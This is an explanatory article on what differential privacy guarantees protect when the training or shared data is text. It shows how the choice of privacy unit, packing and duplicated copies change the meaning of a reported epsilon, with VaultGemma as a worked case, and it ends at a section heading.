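# What a formal privacy guarantee protects when the data is text

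## What does differential privacy promise, and where does the privacy unit enter?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for computing on sensitive data. It limits how much the published result of a computation, such as a census table or a trained neural network, can reveal about any single item in the data behind it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. The US Census Bureau adopted a version of it for the 2020 census, and technology companies use it for statistics about their users. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google software library used to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, under a DP guarantee from the start.

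The older way to protect people in a dataset was to remove their names, and it failed repeatedly. Netflix once released film ratings without names for a contest, and researchers identified some of the raters by matching their scores against ratings the same people had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database. The guide *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* uses this case to explain why the field moved on. Anyone who removes names has to guess what else an adversary knows. DP doesn't require that guess, because it is a condition on the procedure that processes the data and holds whatever else an adversary knows.

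The standard does not specify what counts as a "single item." In a hospital table with one row per patient, it is clearly one patient's row. In text, it could be a sentence, an email or everything a person ever typed. Researchers call this item the privacy unit, and every number in a DP guarantee depends on which unit is chosen.

### The inequality

Call a procedure randomised if running it twice on the same data can give different results. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbouring if they differ in exactly one privacy unit. A randomised procedure M is then (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

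P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that the output lands in S when the procedure runs on D. The right side is the same probability for D′, multiplied by e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. S can be any outcome an adversary might look for, such as "the model completes Jane Smith's name with her diagnosis". The inequality must hold for every pair, so it also holds with D and D′ swapped, and neither dataset can make an outcome much more likely than the other does.

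Epsilon (ε) limits how far apart the probabilities can be. When ε and δ are both 0, the output cannot depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 1, one probability can be up to about 2.7 times the other, and at ε = 10, up to about 22,000 times. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), analysts who publish simple statistics usually choose an ε below 1, while people who train neural networks usually accept values up to 10.

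*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post by the blogger Ted, illustrates DP with an older survey technique. A researcher asks people whether they took illegal drugs last week. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth; on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second coin. A drug user then says yes with probability 75%, and anyone else with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is three, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. Nobody can infer much from one person's yes, but the total is informative. If 400 people in 1,000 say yes, about 250 of those answers come from the second coin. That leaves about 150 yes answers among the about 500 truthful ones, or 30%.

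### What epsilon and delta mean for an adversary

Suppose an adversary knows every unit in the dataset except one, and knows exactly what that last unit would look like, but not whether it was in the data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the adversary's odds that the unit was present by a ratio, the probability of that output with the unit present divided by its probability with the unit absent. When δ is zero, DP caps that ratio at e^ε.

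An adversary who starts at even odds can therefore end at odds of at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

For ε = 1 this comes to 73%, and for ε = 2 to 88%. The belief can also fall, but no lower than 27% and 12% respectively. Larger values of ε soon stop being reassuring. Ted calculates that at ε = 5, a suspicion of 10% can rise to 94%.

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) proved in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* that, when δ is zero, a procedure is ε-DP if and only if the cap on belief holds for every dataset, every target and every prior. They also found that the largest possible jump in belief at ε = 1, about 24 percentage points, occurs when the adversary starts at 38%, somewhat below even odds.

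The cap limits only what the adversary learns because the unit was in the data. If a medical study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer will raise its estimate of every smoker's risk, including smokers who never took part. DP does not prevent this, nor should it, since finding such things out is the purpose of the study. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) bases its measure of risk on the same comparison, between a world with the person in the dataset and a world without. So the guarantee still holds if the adversary learns a fact from the other units. This is harmless when the fact is a general one about smokers, but less so when it is about one particular person.

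A procedure can satisfy (ε, δ)-DP without keeping within ε with probability 1 − δ, as Kazan and colleagues point out. The usual explanation of delta (δ) is therefore wrong. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), for example, describes it as allowing for the possibility that the plain guarantee breaks with probability δ. Kazan and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker guarantee. In their example, employees answer a yes-or-no question about their manager, who sees only a noisy count with ε = 0.1 and δ = one in ten million. If the manager starts at even odds about one employee's answer, their estimate will end between roughly 48% and 52% with probability at least 99%. The usual explanation would imply that this fails only one time in ten million.

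Ponomareva and colleagues argue from the worst case that δ should be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. In that case, a procedure has probability δ, for each record, of producing an output that reveals the record with certainty, so an adversary can expect δn such successes. At δ = 1/n, a procedure that picks one record at random and prints it in full satisfies the definition. The normally distributed noise that people use in practice does not fail this way. When the privacy loss exceeds the stated ε, a looser bound usually still holds.

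### How a neural network gets its guarantee

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Ordinary training, called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeats a single step thousands of times. The trainer takes a batch of examples, computes for each one a gradient (the direction in parameter space along which the error on that example grows fastest), averages the gradients, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so leave a mark on the model that an adversary can later find. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues adapted to deep networks, changes the step as follows:

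1. Draw a random batch, in which each training example has the same small probability q of appearing, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately and clip it. If its length exceeds a threshold C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it alone. In symbols, g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
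4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters with the result.
5. Enter the privacy cost of the step in a running account, which at the end of training yields epsilon and delta for the whole run.

The proof depends on clipping, which ensures that adding or removing one example moves the sum by at most C. The trainer can then scale the noise to C. At σ = 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 4C, four times the largest shift one example can cause. Choosing batches at random strengthens the guarantee because the adversary does not know which steps used a given example.

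The epsilon a developer reports can depend heavily on the method used to add up privacy losses. If an analyst publishes the results of two procedures, each ε-DP, the pair together is 2ε-DP. Over thousands of steps, simple addition gives totals too large to be useful, so much research has gone into proving tighter bounds. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues report that the best general theorem of the time gave an epsilon of 9.34, while their own method gave 1.26. Setting delta aside, this lowers the maximum certainty that an adversary who starts at even odds can reach from 99.99% to 78%, although the training and the model are unchanged. The reported epsilon is therefore the lowest upper bound that someone has proved. Researchers also attack the model themselves to estimate a lower bound on the leakage. McKenna and colleagues note that such audits often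 find far less leakage than the proof allows, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one.

A proof also covers only the procedure that someone analysed. Abadi and colleagues assume independent random batches in their analysis, but mention that in practice one shuffles the examples and divides them into batches for efficiency. Many developers have done the same since. McKenna and colleagues state that this substitution invalidates the guarantee. They warn that such faults are hard to notice because a training run with broken privacy looks normal and may even produce a more accurate model. An engineer can fix this problem by changing the code or the analysis.

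The choice of unit cannot be repaired in this way. The unit enters in the first two steps of the list above, where the trainer samples examples and clips their gradients. The proof requires only separate contributions, each of length at most C, regardless of what an example contains, and the guarantee covers whatever produced one contribution. If the trainer clips the gradient of each training example, the result is record-level DP. Ponomareva and colleagues also describe an algorithm in which the trainer samples users instead. For each sampled user, the trainer runs several training steps on a copy of the model using that user's data, then clips the copy's total change to length C. The trainer adds noise to the sum of these changes over users. The noise formula is the same, and the final epsilon may be the same too, but the result is user-level DP, in which neighbouring datasets differ in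 everything attributed to one user. The same choice arises in federated training, where the data stay on the devices or servers of separate "clients". According to *DataGuard* (2026), clipping the gradient of a client's whole batch hides whether the client took part, while clipping each example's gradient hides whether a particular record was included.

In the library of McKenna and colleagues, the programmer sets the level of clipping. An epsilon of 2 means different things at different levels, so a reader can't tell from epsilon alone what is protected. In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what a public label for DP systems should contain, eight experts stressed the need to state the privacy unit, and one called the guarantee "meaningless if you don't have that".

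### Three ways to be a neighbour

Besides choosing the unit, a privacy definition must specify how that unit may differ between two neighbouring datasets. Three conventions are common. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has a unit that the other lacks. Under replace-one, both datasets have the same number of units, but the contents of one unit differ. Under zero-out, a blank replaces one unit, which keeps the dataset's size fixed but otherwise behaves much like removal.

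For the same epsilon, a replace-one guarantee is about twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues explain this with a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Adding or removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2, which is harder to hide. Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, treat a replacement as two changes, one removal and one addition.

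The conventions also differ in whether they protect the number of records. Under replace-one, all neighbours have the same size, so an analyst may publish the exact count at any epsilon, which *A glossary of differential privacy terms* calls counter-intuitive. Under add-or-remove, the count is itself sensitive. Hardly anyone will care about this for a corpus of millions of documents, but someone might for a register of patients at a small clinic, and few readers of the guarantee would think to check which convention it uses.

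### Several units at once

A person's information often sits in more than one privacy unit, which raises the question of what the guarantee gives that person. Kazan and colleagues list units from real deployments, including one user per day and whether a user made a trip in a given week. With the first of these, someone who uses a service every day for a month has about 30 units.

DP does imply something for such a person, called group privacy, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Let D₀ and D_k differ in k units. Change one unit at a time, which gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k, each a neighbour of the next. Write p₀, p₁, p₂ … for the probability that the output lands in S on each of them. The definition gives

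p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ

and also p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ. Putting the second into the first,

p₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₂ + δ(1 + e^ε)

Every further link multiplies the first term by another e^ε and adds another power of e^ε to the bracket. After k links,

p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · p_k + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The bracket is a geometric series, and for ε above zero its sum is (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). So a procedure that is (ε, δ)-DP for one unit is, for k units together, DP with

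epsilon = kε and delta = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

which is the form in which Steinke and Steinke state it. Abadi and colleagues describe this property as a graceful degradation of the guarantee when one individual contributes several inputs. How graceful it is depends on k. Starting from an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million:

| Units together (k) | Epsilon | Highest belief from even odds, if delta were zero | Delta |
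|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.0000037 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.000086 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.013 |
| 15 | 15 | over 99.9999% | 1.9 |

In the last row, delta exceeds 1. Probabilities never exceed 1, so every procedure then satisfies the inequality, including one that prints the data. The guarantee is of little use well before that point. At ten units, an adversary can go from 50% confidence to near certainty, and the chance of something worse is above 1%.

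Starting with an extremely small delta can keep the user-level delta acceptable, but the user-level epsilon may still be too large. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a limit of 20 examples per user, an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻²⁴. Using a slightly looser formula than the one above, they get a reasonable user-level delta of about 0.000005. But the user-level epsilon is 40, which is too large to be respectable, since e^40 has 18 digits. They conclude that a trainer who wants to protect users may do better to clip per user from the start, or to allow fewer examples from each.

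The formula uses only the inequality itself. Someone who also knows the shape of the noise can often prove a smaller privacy loss for a group, and the library of McKenna and colleagues includes this kind of accounting. But every version needs a value for k. Ponomareva and colleagues can calculate one because the trainer they imagine has capped k. When nobody knows how many units a person's information appears in, there is no value to use for k.

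### The form of a formal guarantee

Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025), in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, their study of the US census, write DP in a more general way that makes its structure easier to see. In slightly simplified notation, a procedure M satisfies the guarantee if, for all the pairs of datasets under comparison,

(distance between the output distributions of M on D and on D′) ≤ ε · d(D, D′)

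Here d is a distance between datasets, and the privacy unit is whatever differs between two datasets at distance 1. For pure DP (δ = 0), this formula already includes the group privacy bound, which is kε at distance k.

Written this way, the guarantee has three parts: a relation that defines which pairs of inputs count as close, a requirement for how similar the outputs must be on those pairs, and a proof that the procedure meets the requirement on all of them. Other formal guarantees about machine learning have the same structure. In certified robustness, each close pair is an input and a slightly altered version of it, and the model must give the same output on both. In provable unlearning, a model after a deletion must match or nearly match a model that never saw the deleted data.

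The proof assumes a relation that determines which datasets are compared. It does not establish that the relation was chosen well, and a poor choice can even lower epsilon. The Census Bureau, for example, must publish the population of each state exactly, so its guarantee can compare only datasets that agree on those totals. Every further statistic that the Bureau publishes exactly removes more pairs of datasets from the comparison, so the epsilon of a given procedure can only stay the same or fall. Bailie and colleagues describe the extreme case: if the exact statistics determine the whole dataset, no two different datasets remain to compare, and an agency can publish everything it holds with a correctly proven epsilon of zero while protecting nobody. They also give a practical example. If the Bureau had processed the 2020 data with a method resembling its older one, which swaps households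 between places, the nominal epsilon would have been lower than the one it reported, but many more statistics would have been published exactly. They conclude that epsilon is a relative measure, whose units depend on the other choices in the definition.

A table of patients or households has a natural candidate for the relation, since each row describes one patient or household. But Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argued in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that DP carries over to language models only under the assumption, usually unstated, that text records are well defined and that each corresponds to one piece of somebody's private information.

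## What counts as one record in a body of text?

Unlike a table, text has no ready-made rows, so someone has to decide how to divide it into records. *PIMENTO* (2026) explains that the facts about one person may be scattered across many tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), sentences and documents. It proposes first converting the text into a relational database, which gives differential privacy rows to work on, although someone still has to design those rows. Most developers divide the text itself instead of converting it.

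A short invented email thread shows why it matters how text is divided into records. Maya writes to her colleague Tom, "I can't come on Thursday. Priya starts chemotherapy." Tom replies, "I'm so sorry. Is Priya at Northfield?", and Maya answers, "Yes. Nobody at work knows about the chemo." Northfield is a cancer hospital. Priya is Maya's wife and wrote none of the emails. The thread has 23 words in six sentences, and three of those sentences point to Priya's illness.

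Noise can enter at two stages. A company that trains a model on stored emails can add it during training, as in DP-SGD, though the company itself still sees the emails. Alternatively, Maya can add noise to the text herself before she shares it, for example before she pastes the thread into a chatbot. Researchers call this local DP. There is no larger dataset for the text to hide in, so any two texts x and y that Maya might have written count as neighbours, and for every possible output z

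P[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε · P[M(y) = z]

At a small epsilon, this condition requires that a soup recipe be almost as likely as the original thread to produce the same rewritten text, which makes the rewrite useless to the chatbot. Many developers therefore apply the inequality to one word, or even one character, at a time.

### Characters

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, use the smallest unit, a single character. Neighbouring texts differ in one character, as "Priya" and "Priza" do. The researchers' program keeps each character of a prompt with probability e^ε / (93 + e^ε) and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93 printable characters at random. It leaves spaces unchanged. At ε = 5.5, a character survives with probability 72%, and all five letters of "Priya" survive with probability 20%.

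The user sends the garbled prompt to a remote language model, with an instruction to repair the text and then summarise it. The method relies on the model being able to repair common words from their context but not rare strings such as surnames and phone numbers. Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested this on 1,304 medical records and 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. For the medical records, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini restored the following shares of words:

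| Epsilon per character | Sensitive words restored | Other words restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 42.9% |
| 5.5 | 17.9% | 70.0% |
| 6 | 33.9% | 83.1% |
| 6.5 | 64.0% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 96.9% |

They recommend 5.5 for this model. At that setting, a second attempt at repair raised the share of sensitive words restored only to 19.3%. They also found that their method, character noise, preserved the content of summaries better than an older method that replaces whole words, at similar levels of protection.

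The formal guarantee contributes little to this result. Epsilons add up over the characters of a word, so "chemotherapy", with twelve letters, has an epsilon of 66. A rare name is protected because its spelling is hard to guess, and how hard depends on who is guessing. The experiments used GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from 2024, and a stronger model may restore more. Batan Arachchige and colleagues advise choosing epsilon against a strong model, and they acknowledge that an adversary with a patient list or staff directory could look for the name that fits.

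A more basic limitation is that they counted only identifiers as sensitive, such as names, places, phone numbers and record numbers, and not diagnoses. A model can often restore an ordinary word like "chemotherapy", and the experiment would score this as a success because the prompt remains useful. The method might hide Priya's name, but anyone who knows that the prompt came from Maya would still learn that someone close to her has cancer.

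### Words and tokens

Most early work on rewriting text with differential privacy treated each word as one record. A program looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar meanings lie close together. It adds noise to them and outputs a word near the result. For example, "Priya starts chemotherapy" might become "Anjali begins radiotherapy".

Nearly all of these methods use a weaker form of local DP, called metric DP, in which the permitted ratio of probabilities grows with the distance d between two inputs:

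P[M(x) = z] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, y)) · P[M(y) = z]

An adversary will struggle to tell whether Maya wrote "chemotherapy" or "radiotherapy", because the two words lie close together. The guarantee is much weaker for words that lie far apart, such as "chemotherapy" and "school". The method can therefore hide which treatment Priya is having while leaving it fairly clear that she is having one.

Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, set out several weaknesses of this approach. The output always has as many words as the input. Suppose x has 23 words and y has 24, and let S be the set of all 23-word texts. The output falls in S with probability 1 for x and 0 for y, so the definition of DP requires

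1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

which holds only if δ is 1, and then there is no protection at all. Developers avoid the problem by comparing only texts of equal length. The length of Maya's thread is then outside the guarantee.

Epsilon also grows with every word. If each word has an epsilon of 3, the thread's 23 words together have an epsilon of 69. Metric DP makes this growth hard to see. The distance between two texts is usually the sum of the distances between their words, so longer texts tend to be further apart, and the bound loosens while the reported epsilon stays the same. Mattern and colleagues give the example of two authors who differ only in whether they put "today" at the start or the end of a sentence. Making the sentence longer increases the distance between their versions but reveals nothing more about either author.

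The remaining weaknesses of word-level methods are linguistic. When Mattern and colleagues ran one such method at ε = 8, 17.3% of words changed type, for example from noun to adjective, which usually breaks the grammar. The words also stay in their original order, and other researchers have identified authors from sentence structure alone. In tests on film and business reviews, the word-level methods gave little protection against software that identifies authors.

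Context can also reveal words that the noise replaced. If noise turns "chemo" into "piano" in Maya's last email but leaves "Northfield" and "starts chemotherapy" recognisable, a reader can work out what she wrote. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) asked language models to reconstruct restaurant and shop reviews, mental health forum posts and Enron emails after word-level rewriting. The models could recover much of the original meaning, which sometimes made attacks on privacy more successful. In other settings, the reconstructed text was more readable and harder to attack than the noisy text. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that whoever adds the noise should also run the reconstruction and release only its result.

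Newer methods let a language model paraphrase the text, which can change the length and structure of a sentence. They randomise the model's choice of each token, and raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, lowers epsilon. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) used temperatures of 1.75, 1.5 and 1.25 for one such method, DP-Prompt, with epsilons of 1.14, 1.33 and 1.6 per token. Epsilon adds up across tokens, so a paraphrase of 30 tokens, about the length of Maya's thread, has a total epsilon between 34 and 48, a much weaker guarantee than the one for each token.

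A guarantee computed by adding up token budgets may cover only some pairs of texts. *STAMP* (2026) sorts tokens into groups, gives each group its own epsilon, and proves a guarantee for a whole text by summing over its tokens. The theorem covers only pairs of texts whose tokens belong to the same groups in the same order, so it does not protect the pattern of groups. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) instead fixes one epsilon for the document and divides it among the pieces, which makes results for different documents comparable. But the shares are small. With an epsilon of 10 for the whole thread, each of its 23 words would get about 0.43.

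### Sentences

A sentence-level method applies one epsilon to the whole sentence. DP-BART, for example, turns the sentence into a single embedding, adds noise to it, and generates a new sentence from the result. Any two sentences count as neighbours, so the guarantee hides much more than a word-level guarantee with the same epsilon.

Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*. They ran six rewriting methods on four collections of short texts, including flight enquiries and customer reviews. In each trial, an attacker saw a rewritten text and two candidate originals and had to pick the true original. Li and colleagues used the success rate over 10,000 trials to calculate a measured epsilon, which runs from 0 for an attacker who does no better than guessing to about 7.5 for one who is always right. Two sentence-level methods, ADePT and DP-BART,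 stayed close to 0 even at nominal epsilons of 1,000 and above. The methods whose epsilon is stated per token had clearly higher measured epsilons at the same nominal epsilon. A method that replaces short subject-verb-object statements fell in between.

In one example, a reviewer asks the site not to share their name or email address. At a nominal epsilon of 1,000, DP-Prompt reproduced the review almost word for word, while DP-BART produced a line of website boilerplate unrelated to it. Both outputs are consistent with the guarantees, because the 1,000 applies to each token in DP-Prompt and to the whole sentence in DP-BART. The comparison also shows that the sentence-level methods did so well because their output often had little to do with the input. Classifiers trained on that output performed worse.

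Some rewriting methods keep more of the content and mainly change the style. Arnold (2026) found in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* that rewriting preserved a text's meaning but removed much of what makes it personal, such as markers of interaction, references to context and complex subordinate clauses. This may help hide who wrote a text, but it doesn't protect Priya, because her secret is in the meaning.

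Sentences are also a common unit in training, especially for machine translation, where one example is usually one sentence with its translation. Neighbouring datasets then differ in one sentence. If a developer trained on Maya's thread this way with an epsilon of 2, that guarantee would apply to each sentence separately. For the three sentences about Priya's illness together, group privacy gives an epsilon of 6. Ignoring delta, an adversary who starts at even odds could reach 99.8% confidence that all three were in the data, compared with 88% for a single sentence.

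### Sequences and packing

Large language models usually train on rows of a fixed maximum length, such as 1,024 tokens. Ponomareva and colleagues note in their 2023 guide that basic DP-SGD protects "one row in a batch", so neighbouring datasets differ in one row. They also warn that rows of 32 and 128 tokens give substantially different protection at the same epsilon and delta. VaultGemma's guarantee likewise protects one row.

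Engineers often build these rows without privacy in mind. Documents vary in length, and filling up the short ones with blank tokens wastes computing time, so engineers use packing, which joins several short documents until the row is full. One common version, concat-then-split, joins documents into a long stream and cuts it at regular intervals, regardless of where each document begins or ends. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to generating synthetic data with DP, warns that packing can subtly change what the privacy unit means.

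Maya's thread shows how. With its headers, it might come to 60 tokens. If the cuts fall at random relative to the thread, a text of ℓ tokens touches on average

1 + (ℓ − 1)/L

rows of length L. With rows of 1,024 tokens, the thread lies within a single row 94% of the time. At 128 tokens, a cut runs through it 46% of the time. At 32 tokens, it always occupies two or three rows. Suppose the developer has proved an epsilon of 2 for any change to the contents of one row. The thread then has an epsilon of 2 if it fits into one row, but 6 if it occupies three. An engineer who shortens the rows to save memory has tripled the thread's epsilon, and the reported figure is still 2.

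Even this calculation assumes that blank tokens replace the removed thread. If nothing replaces it, the later text in the stream moves up by 60 tokens, which may change the contents of every later row. Group privacy then has to cover all of those rows, which makes the bound useless.

Packing also causes problems within a row. When the thread shares a row with a canteen menu and a sales report, the trainer clips one gradient for all three. Taking out the thread changes the row without removing it, and a guarantee for adding or removing whole rows is only about half as strong against such a change. Some packing programs also put similar documents together, so a row's contents depend on which other documents are in the dataset. In their 2025 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues explain how to correct for these effects by adjusting the noise and the accounting. They recommend that anyone using standard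 DP fine-tuning software turn packing off.

Developers also have an incentive to divide text into small records. With the same batch size, splitting a corpus into more records makes each one less likely to appear in a given training step, which lowers epsilon or lets the developer add less noise. The 2025 guide gives the example of Wikipedia, where a developer can treat either each article or each paragraph as one record. Paragraphs are easier to protect, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only one paragraph of an article.

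### Documents

If the unit is a document, neighbouring datasets differ in one whole document. When Maya's thread counts as one document, the guarantee covers all six sentences at once. When each email counts as a document, the mentions of Priya's illness are again spread over three units. Under either definition, a separate email in which Maya asks her manager for leave to look after Priya falls outside the unit. User-level DP would cover that email too, as long as the developer attributes it to Maya.

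Larger units come at a price, which Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2024), in *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text*, tried to measure. They trained translation systems with DP-SGD, once with each sentence as an example and once with each conversation or speech. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Sentences for training | Documents for training |
|---|---|---|---|
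| BSD | Fictional business conversations, Japanese to English | 20,000 | 670 |
| MAIA | Customer support chats, German and English | 13,380 | 355 |
| Europarl | Speeches in the European Parliament, German and English | 1,454,229 | 143,706 |

They set epsilon to 1 and 10, and also to those values multiplied by the number of utterances in the longest document. The longest chat in MAIA has 99 utterances, so epsilon went as high as 990 there. They did not derive the document-level guarantee from the sentence-level one, because delta can exceed 1 over that many sentences.

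Vu and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference. On single sentences from MAIA at ε = 10, the sentence-level system scored about 35, while all the document-level systems scored low. On BSD, a document-level system first trained on a large public dataset trailed the sentence-level system by about 10 points at epsilons above 10. On Europarl, the systems performed almost equally well without DP, but with DP, the document-level system without prior public training failed to learn to translate. The main reason is that document-level training has fewer records. Training on 355 documents instead of 13,380 sentences requires more noise to reach the same epsilon. Long texts are also harder to learn from.

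Vu and colleagues then tested whether the larger unit gives better protection. Their attacker already had a sentence and guessed that it was in the training data if the system's error on it was below a threshold. They counted the names and other personal details in the training sentences that the attacker correctly identified. On MAIA, those sentences contained about 80% of such details when the sentence-level system was trained without DP, and about 40% when it was trained at ε = 10. When the systems were trained at the document level, they contained none at any epsilon tried. Vu and colleagues conclude that document-level training resists the attack better.

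The experiment cannot fully support this conclusion. The threshold came from the sentence-level system trained without noise. A document-level system that translates single sentences badly will rarely have an error below that threshold, so the attacker will identify almost nothing, whether or not the system has retained personal details. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the system learned little. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that proving document-level privacy is stronger in practice would require a better attack that accounts for the connections between sentences. The loss of quality is clearer, although two of the datasets are very small.

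### Papers that do not name their unit

Researchers usually make synthetic text by fine-tuning a language model on private text with DP and then having it generate new text, which others can use without access to the originals. According to the 2025 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, most papers in this field do not discuss the privacy unit. Ponomareva and colleagues infer that these papers protect one training example, but an example can be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document, depending on how the researchers prepared the data.

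According to the guide, comparing results across different text units is largely meaningless, and protecting single examples usually means little in real applications. It recommends protecting users or larger groups where possible. If developers have to use a smaller unit, for instance because they cannot tell which records belong to the same person, it recommends that they document the compromise and publish it with the data.

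## What happens when the same text appears in many records?

People often copy text. Most email programs put the earlier messages under each reply, so Maya's sentence about Priya's chemotherapy would appear in all three emails of her short thread. News agencies send one story to hundreds of papers, and programmers paste the same licence into every file. Record-level DP counts each copy as a separate unit, so a secret that appears in many records has much weaker protection than the reported epsilon suggests.

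VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in September 2025, is a well-documented case. It has a billion parameters and was, at its release, the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start.

### What Google guarantees

*VaultGemma* (2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for its model. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens "after sampling and packing". Google's engineers started from the training data of Gemma 2, an earlier model without DP. This data contained 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. They sampled some sources more heavily than others based on quality, so a document could enter the mixture up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. They then packed the documents into sequences. If the same sequence occurs twice because a document was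 sampled twice, the guarantee counts it as two separate units.

Thirteen trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion such sequences. If Google trained on all of them, delta is slightly larger than one divided by the number of records, which is well above what Ponomareva and colleagues recommend. But their worst case does not arise with normally distributed noise.

In *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". Its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it. Sinha and McKenna add that user-level DP would be better where data maps clearly to users.

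The claim about single sequences is fair if the concern is whether the model will recite something. Suppose a ten-digit phone number appears in only one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would produce the number with a probability of one in ten billion. Training on the sequence can raise that probability to at most 7.4 times its original value, plus delta, for a total still below one in a billion. The claim is less justified if the concern is whether the sequence was in the data at all, since an adversary who starts at even odds could still become 88% confident that it was.

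### Seven copies of one sequence

Clipping limits how far one sequence can move the model in a single step. But copies of the same text push the model in nearly the same direction, so seven copies can move it up to seven times as far while the noise stays the same. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in an average batch. Its training data held 12.7 billion sequences, so each one was used about four times, and seven copies contributed about 28 gradients.

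The group privacy formula turns Google's guarantee for one sequence into a guarantee for k copies together:

| Copies (k) | Epsilon | Highest belief for an adversary who starts at 0.1%, if delta were zero | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 6 | 29% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 14 | 99.9% | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 99.9998% | 0.008 |
| 12 | 24 | over 99.9999% | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | over 99.9999% | 3.4 |

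At seven copies, the bound gives almost no protection against an adversary who wants to know whether the text was in the data. Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand could become nearly certain. The bound gives a little more protection against the model reciting a long random string. If a model trained without the copies would practically never produce the string, multiplying that probability by e^14, or about 1.2 million, still leaves it negligible. The chance of recitation is then at most about delta, which is one in 50,000 at seven copies. This limit rises to 0.8% at ten copies and 46% at twelve, and from thirteen copies on there is no limit.

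Seven copies can also occupy more than seven sequences. A 100-token passage has about a 10% chance of crossing a boundary between sequences, so with seven copies there is an even chance that at least one is split and counts twice. A 3,000-token document sampled seven times occupies about 27 sequences.

The general formula gives loose upper bounds. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) gives a tighter method that uses the details of DP-SGD. Copies seldom land in the same batch. If each copy enters a batch with probability q, the number in a batch follows a binomial distribution, and the sum of the gradients shifts by at most that number times the clipping threshold. Ganesh calculates the privacy loss from this random shift and adds up the losses over all steps. In a test setting with 2,000 steps and q = 0.01, epsilon at a fixed delta grew almost in proportion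 to the number of copies, even when it reached about 50. Under a slightly looser version of the general formula, epsilon grew exponentially.

If VaultGemma behaves similarly, the tighter method would keep delta small for many more copies, but seven copies would still have an epsilon of about 14 at that delta. Outsiders cannot check this exactly. Dreben's *Two numbers from VaultGemma* lists six details missing from Google's public materials, including the sampling rate and the clipping threshold.

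The number seven includes only the repeats that Google created. If a hundred websites carry the same page, the data may contain it as a hundred separate documents, and Google may have sampled each one several times. Duplication in web data follows a power law, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), with a small proportion of the text occurring very many times. Much of this text is harmless, such as famous speeches and stock phrases. But a leaked customer list, or an address that strangers repost out of spite, can spread in the same way, and neither Google nor the person affected knows how many copies there are.

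### Two tests, 0% and 7.6%

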